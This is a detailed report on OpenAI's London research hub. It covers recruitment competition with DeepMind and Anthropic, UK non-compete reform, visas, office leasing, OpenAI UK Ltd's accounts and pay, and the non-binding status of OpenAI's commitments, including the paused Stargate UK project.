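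Not all of this is strong evidence. A count of investment projects doesn't separate laboratories from sales offices. Anthropic mentioned its British customers before it mentioned talent, and Wiseman's company is Anthropic's landlord.

A more serious objection is that frontier research requires rare experience. London could have thousands of good machine-learning engineers but only a few dozen people who have made important decisions in a large training run. Some of the most senior have already left. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important AI coding project at Google, and Koray Kavukcuoglu both moved from Britain to California.

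### New doctorates and experienced staff

OpenAI praised both Britain's universities and its existing experts, but recruiting a new graduate is very different from recruiting a rival's employee.

People who have just finished a doctorate in machine learning know how to choose a question, design an experiment and work out why it failed, but very few have helped run pretraining on tens of thousands of processors, because universities can't afford it. They are relatively easy to hire, since they seldom have a long notice period to serve or company shares to give up. OpenAI's phrase "machine learning and the sciences" suggests it would also consider physicists or biologists who have learned to work with AI.

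An experienced researcher from a rival already knows which promising ideas fail on large models, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of expensive experiments. OpenAI's London vacancy on its Training team was aimed at such researchers, since it asked for people who had contributed to major training runs. A team of 30 can also supervise only a few beginners at once. In the short run, OpenAI probably needs DeepMind's staff more than it needs new graduates.

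In the longer run, graduates matter more to London than researchers who move between its labs. If OpenAI hires ten people from DeepMind, the city has the same number of frontier researchers as before. The total grows only when new people are trained or researchers move to London from elsewhere.

### Hiring from Google DeepMind

Mark Chen told *The Times* that OpenAI had hired from DeepMind before, according to Bowden. British Business Excellence Awards' *OpenAI to make London its largest research hub outside US* (2026) reports that he expected this to continue. On pay, City AM quoted him as promising offers "very competitive with what Google DeepMind is offering".

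Chen's other selling point was OpenAI's culture. He called it "famously a bottom-up lab", where researchers follow their own ideas and the company then bets on the successful ones, and described Google as "slightly more top-down". Chen was trying to hire researchers, so he had every reason to draw that contrast, but several current and former DeepMind employees made a similar complaint. They told Nolan that DeepMind had organised itself more tightly around Gemini, at the expense of open-ended science. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made some research harder to publish, including by placing a six-month embargo on certain sensitive papers.

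Nikolay Savinov, who had worked on Gemini's ability to handle very long texts, left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, who had been working in California, joined OpenAI the same month. These moves show that OpenAI can attract senior DeepMind staff, but not that it can attract them to London.

According to Zeki's figures, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one it lost, down from about twelve in the spring of 2023. OpenAI was hiring 5.7 for each one it lost, and Anthropic 22.

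DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki named Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as the chief beneficiaries. OpenAI can recruit people from DeepMind, but it has to compete for them with companies that have lately done better in the region. It may also struggle to satisfy those who left DeepMind because they disliked building products, since OpenAI builds many products too.

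### Why 2,000 and 30 don't compare

DeepMind has roughly 2,000 employees in Britain, about ten times OpenAI's London staff of around 200. Reports of the February announcement often compare DeepMind's whole British workforce with only OpenAI's 30 London researchers, which makes DeepMind look 67 times as large.

Google has not published how many researchers DeepMind employs in Britain, so an exact comparison isn't possible. If half of the 2,000 were researchers, DeepMind would have about 33 for each of OpenAI's, and if a quarter were, about 17. The ratio also depends on who counts as a researcher. Zeki includes research engineers, machine-learning engineers and "members of technical staff", a title that AI companies give to many kinds of employee. It leaves out managers and people who deal with customers. Under that definition, OpenAI's London total might well be higher than 30.

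Even a perfect count would include researchers with different specialities. Many at DeepMind work on robotics, biology or other sciences, while OpenAI's London group concentrates on general-purpose models.

DeepMind's larger size matters less for recruitment than it seems to, because OpenAI could more than double its London research group by hiring 40 people, equal to 2% of DeepMind's British workforce. According to Zeki, OpenAI's research and engineering staff worldwide has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, the London group would grow from 30 people in February 2026 to about 60 a year later.

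### What slows a move between rivals

A DeepMind researcher who accepts an offer from OpenAI may not be able to start for months. Part of the delay is the notice period, the time between resigning and leaving. An employer can put someone on garden leave during that time, which means paying them to stay at home, away from new projects and confidential information. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period after the job ends.

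TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes DeepMind clauses that kept people who had worked on projects such as Gemini from joining rivals for months. It also reports that some senior researchers were given a full year of paid leave, which one former employee called "forever in AI."

A researcher who resigned on 26 February 2026, the day of OpenAI's announcement, and had to serve three months' notice and then a six-month non-compete could have started at OpenAI on 26 November at the earliest. In February OpenAI was praising London's work on GPT-5.2, but by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of what the researcher knew about training models would have been out of date by then, which is partly the purpose of a non-compete.

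Unvested shares are a financial rather than legal obstacle to leaving an AI company. These companies often promise employees shares that become theirs in stages. Someone promised £800,000 of shares in four equal yearly instalments who leaves after one year gives up £600,000. OpenAI can offer its own shares to make up for the loss. Nolan's interviewees said one reason people left DeepMind was the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

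These obstacles weaken the case for London in particular. California does not enforce non-competes, so OpenAI can hire a Google researcher in Mountain View much faster than one in King's Cross. But the same British rules can keep OpenAI's own London group from losing researchers suddenly, if its contracts contain similar clauses.

### Plans to reform non-competes

British courts already refuse to enforce clauses that go further than an employer reasonably needs. But few employees want to test a clause in court against Google, and a prospective employer may not want to wait for the result.

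In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on changing the law on non-compete clauses. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* lists the options: limiting the clauses' length, banning them completely, banning them for people below a certain salary, or combining that partial ban with a three-month limit for everyone above that salary. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, supported a partial ban with a time limit for higher earners.

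One suggested threshold for a ban on non-compete clauses was £125,140, the income at which Britain's top rate of tax begins, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). Experienced frontier AI researchers usually earn more than that, so a ban that applied only below the threshold would not help them. A three-month limit on clauses above the threshold would shorten a twelve-month clause by nine months.

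Start-ups pressed for more in September 2026, when Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind employees, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. The letter called for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, in Ukrainian). On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. He said he wanted to stop non-competes from being a "drag on innovation", according to *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026).

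Financial and consulting groups asked the government to reform non-compete clauses rather than abolish them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Employers fear that key people will leave quickly and take business plans with them. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argued that companies would respond to a ban by putting more people on garden leave. If DeepMind replaced a six-month non-compete with six more months of notice, OpenAI would wait just as long for its recruit, though DeepMind would have to pay the researcher throughout. The government seems to have noticed this problem, since Burnham said the legislation would also deal with lengthy notice periods.

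The law has not yet changed, so OpenAI still has to recruit under the old rules. The Budget in late October gave employers little clarity about the promised restrictions, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

### Would they move to California?

The premise that some British candidates refuse to relocate has the least direct evidence, and OpenAI has published nothing on how many do. But there are some good examples of people who stayed. Demis Hassabis kept DeepMind in London after selling it to Google and is remaining there as chairman. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's best-known work on reinforcement learning, left in 2026 after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion from investors, though he could presumably have raised money in California too.

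American AI companies have been offering large sums for years, and many of the London researchers who were happy to move have probably done so. Those who remain are more likely to have partners with careers, children at school or other reasons to stay, so a local office may be the only way to hire them.

However, Kavukcuoglu and Borgeaud both moved after long careers in Britain. An important enough job can persuade people who are reluctant to relocate. The London office could therefore lose its best researchers to OpenAI's headquarters, especially if the most interesting work remains there.

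American immigration rules make it hard for some researchers to move to the United States. American companies often bring in foreign specialists on the H-1B, a temporary work visa with an annual limit. Britain's nearest equivalent for leading researchers is the Global Talent visa, which has no such limit. The table gives the main rules as of February 2026, when OpenAI made its announcement.

| | British Global Talent visa | American H-1B visa |
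|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Not generally required | Required |
| Yearly limit | None | 85,000 new visas for most private employers, with a lottery when demand is higher |
| Main cost | £766, plus a health charge of £1,035 a year | Ordinary fees of a few thousand dollars, plus $100,000 for many workers applying from abroad |
| Length | Up to five years at a time, renewable | Three years, usually extendable to six |
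| Changing employer | No new visa needed | New employer must file a petition |

A five-year Global Talent visa therefore cost £5,941 for one person. A presidential proclamation of September 2025 imposed the $100,000 charge for a year, with the option to extend it. An American rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, also gave people with higher wages for their occupation better odds in the H-1B lottery.

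The $100,000 H-1B charge is a small part of the cost of recruiting a star researcher. Star researchers can often qualify instead for the O-1, an American visa for people with extraordinary ability, which has no lottery and no such charge. The H-1B rules probably matter more for a recent PhD graduate without a long record of prizes and publications. A British citizen needs no visa to work in London.

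In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon (2024) used visa records and data on the foreign branches of American multinationals to study whether American visa limits push jobs abroad. The yearly H-1B limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and Glennon examined whether companies that had relied heavily on the visas then expanded more abroad than companies that had not. She also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Chance decided which applications succeeded, so the companies that lost more of them were not necessarily those already planning to grow faster overseas.

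Companies that faced tighter visa limits employed more people abroad. Glennon estimated that multinationals hired about four extra people abroad for every ten visas rejected, and that the most international companies hired about nine. The jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China.

The study makes it plausible that immigration rules encourage companies like OpenAI to hire abroad, but it can't show that those rules led OpenAI to London. Its data predate the company, and Britain was not among the main destinations. OpenAI also opened its London office in 2023, two years before the $100,000 charge. The company did not give visas as a reason for the hub.

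Britain also struggles to attract foreign workers. City AM reported in February that visa applications from overseas technology workers had fallen by 11% in a quarter, although ministers had promised AI specialists faster decisions and refunds of their fees. One quarter's figure for the whole technology industry is weak evidence about a few dozen elite researchers, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone shut out of California will come to London.

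### Working at a distance

When researchers in San Francisco start work at 9 a.m., it is usually 5 p.m. in London. If both groups stop at six, they share one working hour. An engineer who is in London at 10 a.m. and needs a decision from California may wait most of the day for it.

DeepMind did some of its most famous work in London while its parent company was in Mountain View, California. Its researchers there built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind then had its own leadership in London and could make most decisions without waiting for its parent company.

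Google's later experience is much less encouraging. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a laboratory based in California, and staff continued to build Gemini, its main model, on separate continents. This complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Straits Times article. By August 2026 Google, which had two decades' experience of running international offices, had concluded that it needed Gemini's leaders in one place and had gathered most of them in Mountain View.

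*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) includes another explanation for the change, which is that Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for a year because he preferred science. Google also had to combine two laboratories with rival leaders, whereas OpenAI has a small London group and one centre of power. Its London researchers are therefore less likely to be caught in a struggle over who runs the company.

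OpenAI can reduce the problem of the time difference by giving London work that doesn't need constant decisions from California. A team could build an evaluation or clean a dataset largely by itself, while someone adjusting a large training run in progress needs much closer contact with the rest of the team. The time difference is hardest on a team that has to ask permission for every change, so OpenAI has a practical reason to let the London team own whole components, as it promised. But if those components are important, other teams will depend on them, and the London team will still have to coordinate with those teams.

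AI agents may also help researchers work while their colleagues are asleep. In February, Chen described researchers who leave an agent to run an experiment and come back to interpret the results. At the time, Chen thought agents could not design the experiments themselves, which is one reason OpenAI still wanted skilled people. Agents have improved since then, and if they take over more of the design, OpenAI may need fewer researchers in any city.

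### Rivals next door

OpenAI is expanding in London while several other companies are trying to hire the same people. Anthropic had about 200 employees there in April 2026, when it took 158,000 square feet near Euston with room for 800. CoStar says the space is substantially more than 800 people need, so Anthropic may be planning for more. The Euston space would hold about 970 people at the density of OpenAI's King's Cross office, which has 544 places in 88,500 square feet.

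Together, the two companies had about 400 London employees in April and were preparing offices for more than 1,300. Most of the roughly 900 new staff may work in sales, engineering or support, but if 15% were researchers, as in OpenAI's London office, the two companies would be looking for about 140 researchers.

The wider growth is harder to measure, because property companies count AI firms differently.

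| Count | 2025, whole year | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin's figures | 211,000 sq ft | 565,000 sq ft, January to April |
| Knight Frank | 500,000 sq ft | 661,068 sq ft, January to June |
| JLL | Less than half the 2026 figure | More than 700,000 sq ft, January to June |

The Knight Frank figures are from IREI's *AI firms lease more London office space in six months* (2026), and JLL's are from Koopman. AI companies took nearly three times as much space in four months as in the whole of 2025 according to Constantin's article, and about a third more in six months than in the previous year according to Knight Frank. All of these counts show growth, but its speed depends on which companies a property agent includes. Koopman also gives OpenAI's lease as about 95,500 square feet, rather than the 88,500 reported in April.

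A few large deals account for much of the rise. Going by the lease sizes in City AM's *Tech firms sign for 400,000 sq ft of London office space*, Anthropic, OpenAI and the data company Databricks leased about 383,500 square feet within weeks, about two-thirds of the January-to-April total. Databricks mainly sells software for managing data, so its 137,000 square feet are poor evidence of a rush to hire people who can train frontier models.

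Cursor and Replit, which both make AI coding tools, have since chosen London for new offices, and Google has been moving teams into an 11-storey building in King's Cross. This concentration also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep researchers, because someone who joins from DeepMind can later leave for Anthropic without moving house. A foreign office can lose its leading people quickly, as OpenAI's Zurich office did.

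## What the London company costs and who pays for it

OpenAI competes for London's researchers partly on pay, and the accounts of its British subsidiary, OpenAI UK Ltd, give some idea of what that costs. The latest accounts cover spending in 2025, before the hub announcement of February 2026. They are the best public evidence of what OpenAI spends in Britain, because the company must file accounts every year, even when the figures are unflattering. An independent accounting firm audits them, according to OpenAI's *UK Tax Strategy* (2025).

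The table gives the main figures from Ingham's report on the accounts. The 2024 headcount comes from City AM's *OpenAI*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £79.2m | £293m |
| Administrative expenses | £64.6m | £264.1m |
| Staff costs | £60.7m | £258m |
| Research and development costs | £48.2m | £117.8m |
| Employees | 55 | 110 |

The lines overlap. Staff costs make up nearly all the administrative expenses, and most of the research costs are also staff costs.

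### How a research subsidiary earns money

OpenAI UK Ltd earns its turnover by charging the rest of the OpenAI group for research, sales and marketing work, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the accounts. The £293m is therefore not what British users paid for ChatGPT. The company charges what the work cost plus a margin, which accountants call a cost-plus arrangement. OpenAI Ireland, the group's Dublin subsidiary, disclosed the same kind of arrangement with its parent in its *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024.

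If OpenAI UK Ltd spends £100,000 on a researcher and the agreed margin is 10%, it bills its parent £110,000, records that as turnover and makes a profit of £10,000. The profit is the same whether the researcher finds a better way to train models or spends the year on an idea that fails. Hiring nine more researchers on the same pay would raise the company's turnover tenfold without adding any customers.

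Turnover nearly quadrupled in 2025, mainly because costs quadrupled. It exceeded administrative expenses by about £29m, or 11%, compared with about 23% in 2024. These percentages may differ from the agreed margin, because a group can leave some costs out of the calculation or set different margins for research and sales. Tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and OpenAI says its tax planning follows the international guidelines on this.

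OpenAI UK Ltd made a profit of £31.7m before tax and about £20.3m after it, according to 东方财富网. The OpenAI group spent more than $34 billion in 2025 and its net loss grew eightfold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). The British profit comes from the way the parent pays its subsidiary, so it doesn't show that OpenAI makes money in Britain.

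City AM reported a 2024 profit of £4.1m, although turnover exceeded expenses by £14.6m. Tax could account for much of the difference, or the company may have revised its figures later. Outsiders could not have noticed the discrepancy at the time because the company filed its 2024 accounts in the shorter form for small companies. Endole's company data page, *Openai UK Ltd*, lists turnover for that year as unreported.

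The American parent company pays for OpenAI's London office with money from its investors and customers, and seems to pay partly in advance. At the end of 2024, the British company had £42.4m in the bank and owed £39.8m to the rest of the group. City AM said the British company was not expected to repay that debt.

### Who owns the results

The contract between OpenAI UK Ltd and its parent should settle who owns a discovery made in London, but it isn't public. When a subsidiary does research on a cost-plus basis, the parent normally owns the patents, code and other results, because it paid for the work and bore the risk of failure. OpenAI probably follows the same practice. If so, and a London researcher invented a method that saved OpenAI a billion dollars in computing, OpenAI UK Ltd would receive only the researcher's cost plus the margin.

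Legal ownership is different from the ownership OpenAI promised in February. A London team can be responsible for a component of a model while an American company holds the legal rights to it.

The American parent, OpenAI, L.L.C., also controls OpenAI UK Ltd. In early 2026 it was one of the subsidiary's two directors, according to Endole. The other was Robert Wu, who lives in the United States. Directors of a subsidiary often deal mainly with its legal duties, so these appointments don't show who chooses the experiments in London. But there is no sign that anyone in Britain could legally stop OpenAI from closing the London research group or moving its work.

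### How much of the spending is research

Research and development made up about 45% of the British company's expenses in 2025 (£117.8m of £264.1m), down from about 75% the year before. Research spending more than doubled, but all other spending grew about ninefold, from £16.4m to £146.3m.

Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENAI UK LTD (14367667)* lists the company's registered business as research and experimental development. By 2025, more than half of its spending went to other activities. The company attributed its higher turnover to growth in both its research and development and its sales and marketing, but the commercial side seems to have grown much faster than research in the year before OpenAI named London its main foreign research hub.

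That may exaggerate the change in the office. A few senior commercial recruits with large share awards could account for much of the rise, and the company may have changed how it divides costs between research and other work. The accounts for 2026, which should be due by the end of September 2027, will be the first to show whether research made up more of the costs after the announcement.

The 45% is also a poor guide to the number of researchers. At the company's average cost per employee, £117.8m would pay for about 50 people, but OpenAI counted about 30 researchers in London in February 2026. The research costs probably include engineers, and researchers probably cost more than their colleagues.

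Almost all of this money went on staff. Everything else, including rent, travel and lawyers, came to only about £6m. That is far too little for the computing that frontier research needs, so the cost of London's larger experiments must appear elsewhere in the OpenAI group.

OpenAI as a whole spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law. The London company's £117.8m (about $155m) is less than 1% of that. But the group's figure includes a great deal of computing and London's includes hardly any, so London's share of the research staff, or of the useful results, could be several times larger.

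### The £2.3 million employee

Press coverage of the accounts focused on pay. Staff costs were £258m for 110 employees, an average of about £2.3m each, up from about £1.1m in 2024. The total consists of £87.3m in wages and salaries (about £794,000 per employee), £168m in share-based compensation (about £1.53m per employee) and nearly £3m in pensions and other benefits.

These are means, and a mean can be far from what a typical employee gets. If 100 of the 110 employees earned £300,000 each in wages, the other ten would share the remaining £57.3m of the wage bill, or £5.7m each. The mean would still be £794,000, but the median, the pay of the person in the middle, would be £300,000. OpenAI has not published a median for London, but it is probably well below the mean, because 东方财富网 reported that pay inside the company varies widely and that the largest packages go mainly to leading researchers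 on frontier models.

东方财富网 also found that the average package was about 58 times the median income of full-time employees in Britain. It acknowledged that the OpenAI figure includes shares, while the national figure mainly covers ordinary pay. Comparing a mean with a median also makes the gap look even wider.

The £168m is an accounting cost, not an amount OpenAI paid its London staff in cash. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so its shares have no daily market price. According to OpenAI Ireland's 2024 accounts, OpenAI estimates the value of a share award when granting it, with help from outside valuations and its own managers. The group then allocates part of its total share cost to the Irish subsidiary. OpenAI UK Ltd probably uses much the same method, since the share plan covers the whole group.

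Suppose OpenAI awards an engineer shares that it values at £2m, to be earned over four years. In the simplest case, the accounts include a cost of £500,000 a year. The engineer receives £1m before tax if the shares halve in value before the engineer can sell them, or £4m if they double.

The Irish company's share awards depend partly on a performance condition, and it records no cost until that condition is likely to be met. It recorded none in 2023 for this reason, and only €71,231 in 2024, when it had 17 employees. A sudden rise in share costs can therefore reflect a new judgement about old awards as well as more generous new ones. It is not known how much of the British increase came from each.

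Share-based compensation at OpenAI's London company averaged about $2m per employee. The average across OpenAI was $1.5m, The Decoder reported, based on projections for 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because London's is a final figure for 110 people and the other is a projection for around 4,000. But the difference would make sense if an unusually large proportion of the London staff did research.

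### Why wages exceed the advertised salaries

OpenAI's advertisement for a London researcher on its Training team offers £170,000 to £445,000 a year, plus shares. Although this is one of the most demanding jobs in the office, average wages across the whole company, including sales and customer support staff, were higher, at £794,000.

Salaries within the advertised range can't explain the wage bill. Even if all 110 employees had earned the maximum of £445,000, the total would have been about £49m, which leaves more than £38m unaccounted for. Neither OpenAI nor the press reports that broke down the accounts explained the gap.

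One plausible explanation is that advertised pay may exclude bonuses, while the accounts would normally count them as wages. These include the large bonuses companies pay to recruit someone from a rival or to stop someone from leaving. OpenAI may also have approached some senior people privately and given them salaries far above any it advertised.

The £87.3m wage figure may include National Insurance, a social security contribution that British employers owe on top of wages. At Anthropic's British company, these contributions came to 13% of wages in 2024, judging by the figures in City AM's *Anthropic*. At the same rate, OpenAI would have owed around £10m or more in 2025, but only about £3m of its staff costs remains after wages and share awards. Removing contributions from the wage figure at Anthropic's rate would reduce average wages to about £700,000, still well above the advertised maximum.

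The advertisement is a better guide for a job applicant than the £794,000 average because it gives the salary range for a particular job. The average may depend heavily on a few employees and their bonuses.

### The research tax credit

British taxpayers paid for a small part of the London research. OpenAI UK Ltd recorded £4.7m of income from the government's research and development tax credit, equal to 4% of the company's research costs.

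For accounting periods that began on or after 1 April 2024, the credit is 20% of qualifying costs for most companies, according to HMRC's *CIRD115000*, a page in the British tax authority's internal manual. Tax Adviser's *Subcontracting expenditure* explains that the credit is taxable, so a company with £100 of qualifying costs receives £20 and keeps £15 after corporation tax at 25%. If OpenAI's £4.7m is the credit for a single year, its qualifying costs were about £23.5m, a fifth of the £117.8m it recorded as research.

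The share awards are probably the main reason. The government's guidance, *Check what Research and Development (R&D) costs you can claim*, allows companies to claim for salaries, bonuses, pension contributions and employers' National Insurance, but not for rent or capital spending. HMRC's *CIRD83200* also excludes all benefits staff receive "in a non-cash way". Fiscari quotes a passage from the Corporation Tax Act 2009 that refers to "earnings consisting of money". None of these passages mentions share awards by name, but OpenAI presumably can't claim for pay in shares.

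Such a rule would remove a lot of OpenAI's research costs. The company's total expenses excluding share awards were about £96m, so at least £22m of the £117.8m in research costs must have been share awards. The true amount is probably much higher. If share awards made up 65% of research costs, as they did of staff costs overall, the rule would remove about £77m and leave £41m.

That is still more than £23.5m. Some of the remaining pay may have been for work that doesn't count, since the relief covers only projects meant to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. HMRC also expects companies to claim for bonuses only as far as they relate to research, so a payment to persuade someone to leave Google might not qualify. The £4.7m could also relate partly or wholly to an earlier year, when OpenAI's research costs were lower. Cloud computing qualifies, and an AI company's claim for it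 could be very large, but OpenAI UK Ltd seems to have paid for little of it.

The rules are more complicated for a company that does research for another. Under the guidance for periods since April 2024, the company that decided the research was necessary makes the claim. This would normally prevent a subsidiary from claiming for work its parent ordered. But the rules that Fiscari quotes make an exception when the customer's business isn't subject to British tax, and the exception probably covers the London company's American parent.

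If, to claim the credit, OpenAI UK Ltd had to prove that it initiated and planned the research itself, that would be good evidence that London chose some of its own projects. If it relied on the exception, we can't tell from the credit who was in charge.

The difference between the company's profits before and after tax implies a tax charge of about £11.4m, more than twice the credit. Whether the British public gains overall depends on much more than these two sums.

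### Anthropic's British accounts

Anthropic runs a similar subsidiary in London. Its 2025 accounts were probably due by the end of September 2026, judging by the previous year's deadline in Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*. The latest figures in the press seem to be for 2024, so the fair comparison is with OpenAI's 2024 figures.

| 2024 | OpenAI UK Ltd | Anthropic Limited |
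|---|---|---|
| Employees | 55 | 43 |
| Staff costs | £60.7m | £24m |
| Staff costs per employee | £1.1m | £560,000 |
| Turnover | £79.2m | £29.5m |

OpenAI's British staff cost about twice as much each as Anthropic's. OpenAI's £2.3m for 2025 is about four times Anthropic's £560,000 for 2024, but Anthropic's costs may also have risen sharply in 2025.

Anthropic's wages averaged about £286,000 per employee and its share awards about £223,000. That average wage is well within the range OpenAI advertises for its Training researcher, so OpenAI's average of £794,000 looks unusual even among frontier AI companies in London. Shares made up 40% of Anthropic's costs, compared with 65% of OpenAI's a year later.

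Anthropic's British company probably earns its money in the same way as OpenAI's. Its turnover rose almost sixfold in 2024, from £5m to £29.5m, as its workforce grew from six people to 43. It made a pre-tax profit of £2.6m that year, so its turnover was nearly 10% above its costs, close to the 11% at OpenAI's company in 2025. A cost-plus arrangement would produce such figures automatically, though a subsidiary that sold software to the public could also produce them by chance.

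Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's company-wide staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or at least $1.2m a year. Its London staff cost the equivalent of roughly $700,000 each in 2024. This doesn't show that its British costs have nearly doubled, because most of Anthropic's employees work in America, where pay may be higher. But the newer figure suggests that the 2024 accounts are a poor guide to the pay OpenAI now has to match when both companies want the same London researcher.

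## How binding OpenAI's promises to Britain are

A simple way to judge how firm a commitment is would be to ask what OpenAI stands to lose by abandoning it. The money OpenAI has already spent on its London payroll doesn't oblige it to spend anything next year.

A company that drops a stated intention loses some reputation, but not much if it never gave a number or a date. Dropping a non-binding memorandum also annoys the government that signed it. Breaking a contract costs money because the other side can sue. Money already spent is gone whether the company stays or leaves, so it gives the company a reason to stay only if leaving would waste something useful, such as a newly fitted office or a trained team.

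| OpenAI's undertaking | Kind | Cost of abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with the government, July 2025 | Non-binding memorandum | Goodwill in government |
| Stargate UK, September 2025 | Stated intention | Some reputation |
| Largest research hub abroad, February 2026 | Stated intention | Some reputation, perhaps some recruits |
| King's Cross office, April 2026 | Signed contract | The remaining rent, less whatever a new tenant would pay |
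| London staff costs of £258m in 2025 | Money already spent | Notice and redundancy pay, and the loss of a trained team |

### The memorandum of July 2025

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long and covers three areas. DSIT was the technology department, which Andy Burnham later scrapped. First, the two sides would look for uses of AI in government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education. Second, they would identify "potential routes" to the data centres and other infrastructure the government wanted, which might mean exploring a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has picked for building it. Third, they would work together to understand what AI models can do and what risks they pose, perhaps through a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute.

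The memorandum between OpenAI and the British government is "voluntary, not legally binding", according to its closing text, and it leaves the government free to buy AI from any supplier. Every specific project in it comes after the word "may", while "will" appears mostly with verbs such as "collaborate" and "identify". The memorandum includes no sum of money, number of jobs or deadline, and it does not mention a London office. OpenAI announced its plan to grow in Britain at the same time, but the plan is not part of the memorandum.

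OpenAI was open about this. Its own announcement described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

Some action did follow. By April 2026 OpenAI had given British customers the option of keeping their data in the UK, signed agreements with the Ministry of Justice and launched a training scheme for small businesses, according to Technology Magazine. The AI Security Institute has also kept testing OpenAI's models. All of this was either fairly cheap for OpenAI or likely to bring in customers. The infrastructure plans, which stalled, were neither cheap nor likely to bring in customers.

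### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It is named after Stargate, OpenAI's plan to expand its data centres worldwide, with most of the expansion in the United States. Nvidia would supply the chips, Nscale, a British company that builds and runs data centres, would house them, and OpenAI would be the customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the project would let its models run on computers in Britain for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security.

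The launch text promised several sites but named only Cobalt Park, near Newcastle. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) lists Blyth, further up the coast, as a second site. That may be a mix-up with the growth zone that covers both places, because North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* describes the Blyth data centre campus as a project of another company, QTS.

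OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI models run on, in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying or renting capacity that someone else has built, and saying it would explore this did not oblige OpenAI to take any.

Nscale (2025) announced the same evening that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" on a data centre in Loughton, Essex, with 23,040 chips, but described OpenAI's plans with the words "will explore". Yet Nscale advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 chips in Britain. It could reach that total only by counting all 31,000 of OpenAI's chips, along with Microsoft's 23,040 and another 4,600 for a separate Nvidia scheme. More than half of the advertised commitment was therefore capacity that OpenAI had said it might want in the future.

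Nscale planned 50 megawatts for the chips at Loughton, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, OpenAI's first 8,000 chips would need roughly 17 megawatts and the full 31,000 roughly 67. Cobalt Park has about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The first batch might have fitted into existing buildings if they had room, but the full plan needed new ones, at Cobalt Park or elsewhere. In April 2026 there were no planning applications for more data centre capacity at Cobalt Park and no construction there.

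### Why OpenAI paused it

OpenAI had hoped to use the project's first chips in the first quarter of 2026, but on 9 April it said it was pausing the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would go ahead once "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. OpenAI gave no date for a restart.

The complaint about energy is well founded. British industrial electricity costs more than four times as much as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web. But British power was already expensive when OpenAI launched the project seven months earlier, so high prices alone can't explain why it changed its mind. Computer Weekly refers to *rising* energy costs, which would explain it better.

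A data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid. The Next Web reports that requests for connections grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, an estimated 75 gigawatts of which were for data centres. A developer can build a data centre in two years or less and then wait three to eight years for power.

OpenAI seems to have meant mainly copyright when it referred to regulation. The government had wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected this, and musicians including Elton John campaigned against it. In late March 2026, about two weeks before the pause, ministers adopted a temporary position that did not give AI companies open access to copyrighted works.

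The copyright explanation fits the timing, but its logic is weaker. OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run its models, while the copyright dispute is about training them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation was "laughable", because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. OpenAI was also enlarging a London research office whose head runs data research programmes, which would be odd if British copyright law were driving it away. The expansion could still be consistent with the copyright explanation if the law treats copying on a server in Texas differently from copying on a server near Newcastle, even when the person giving the instructions is in London.

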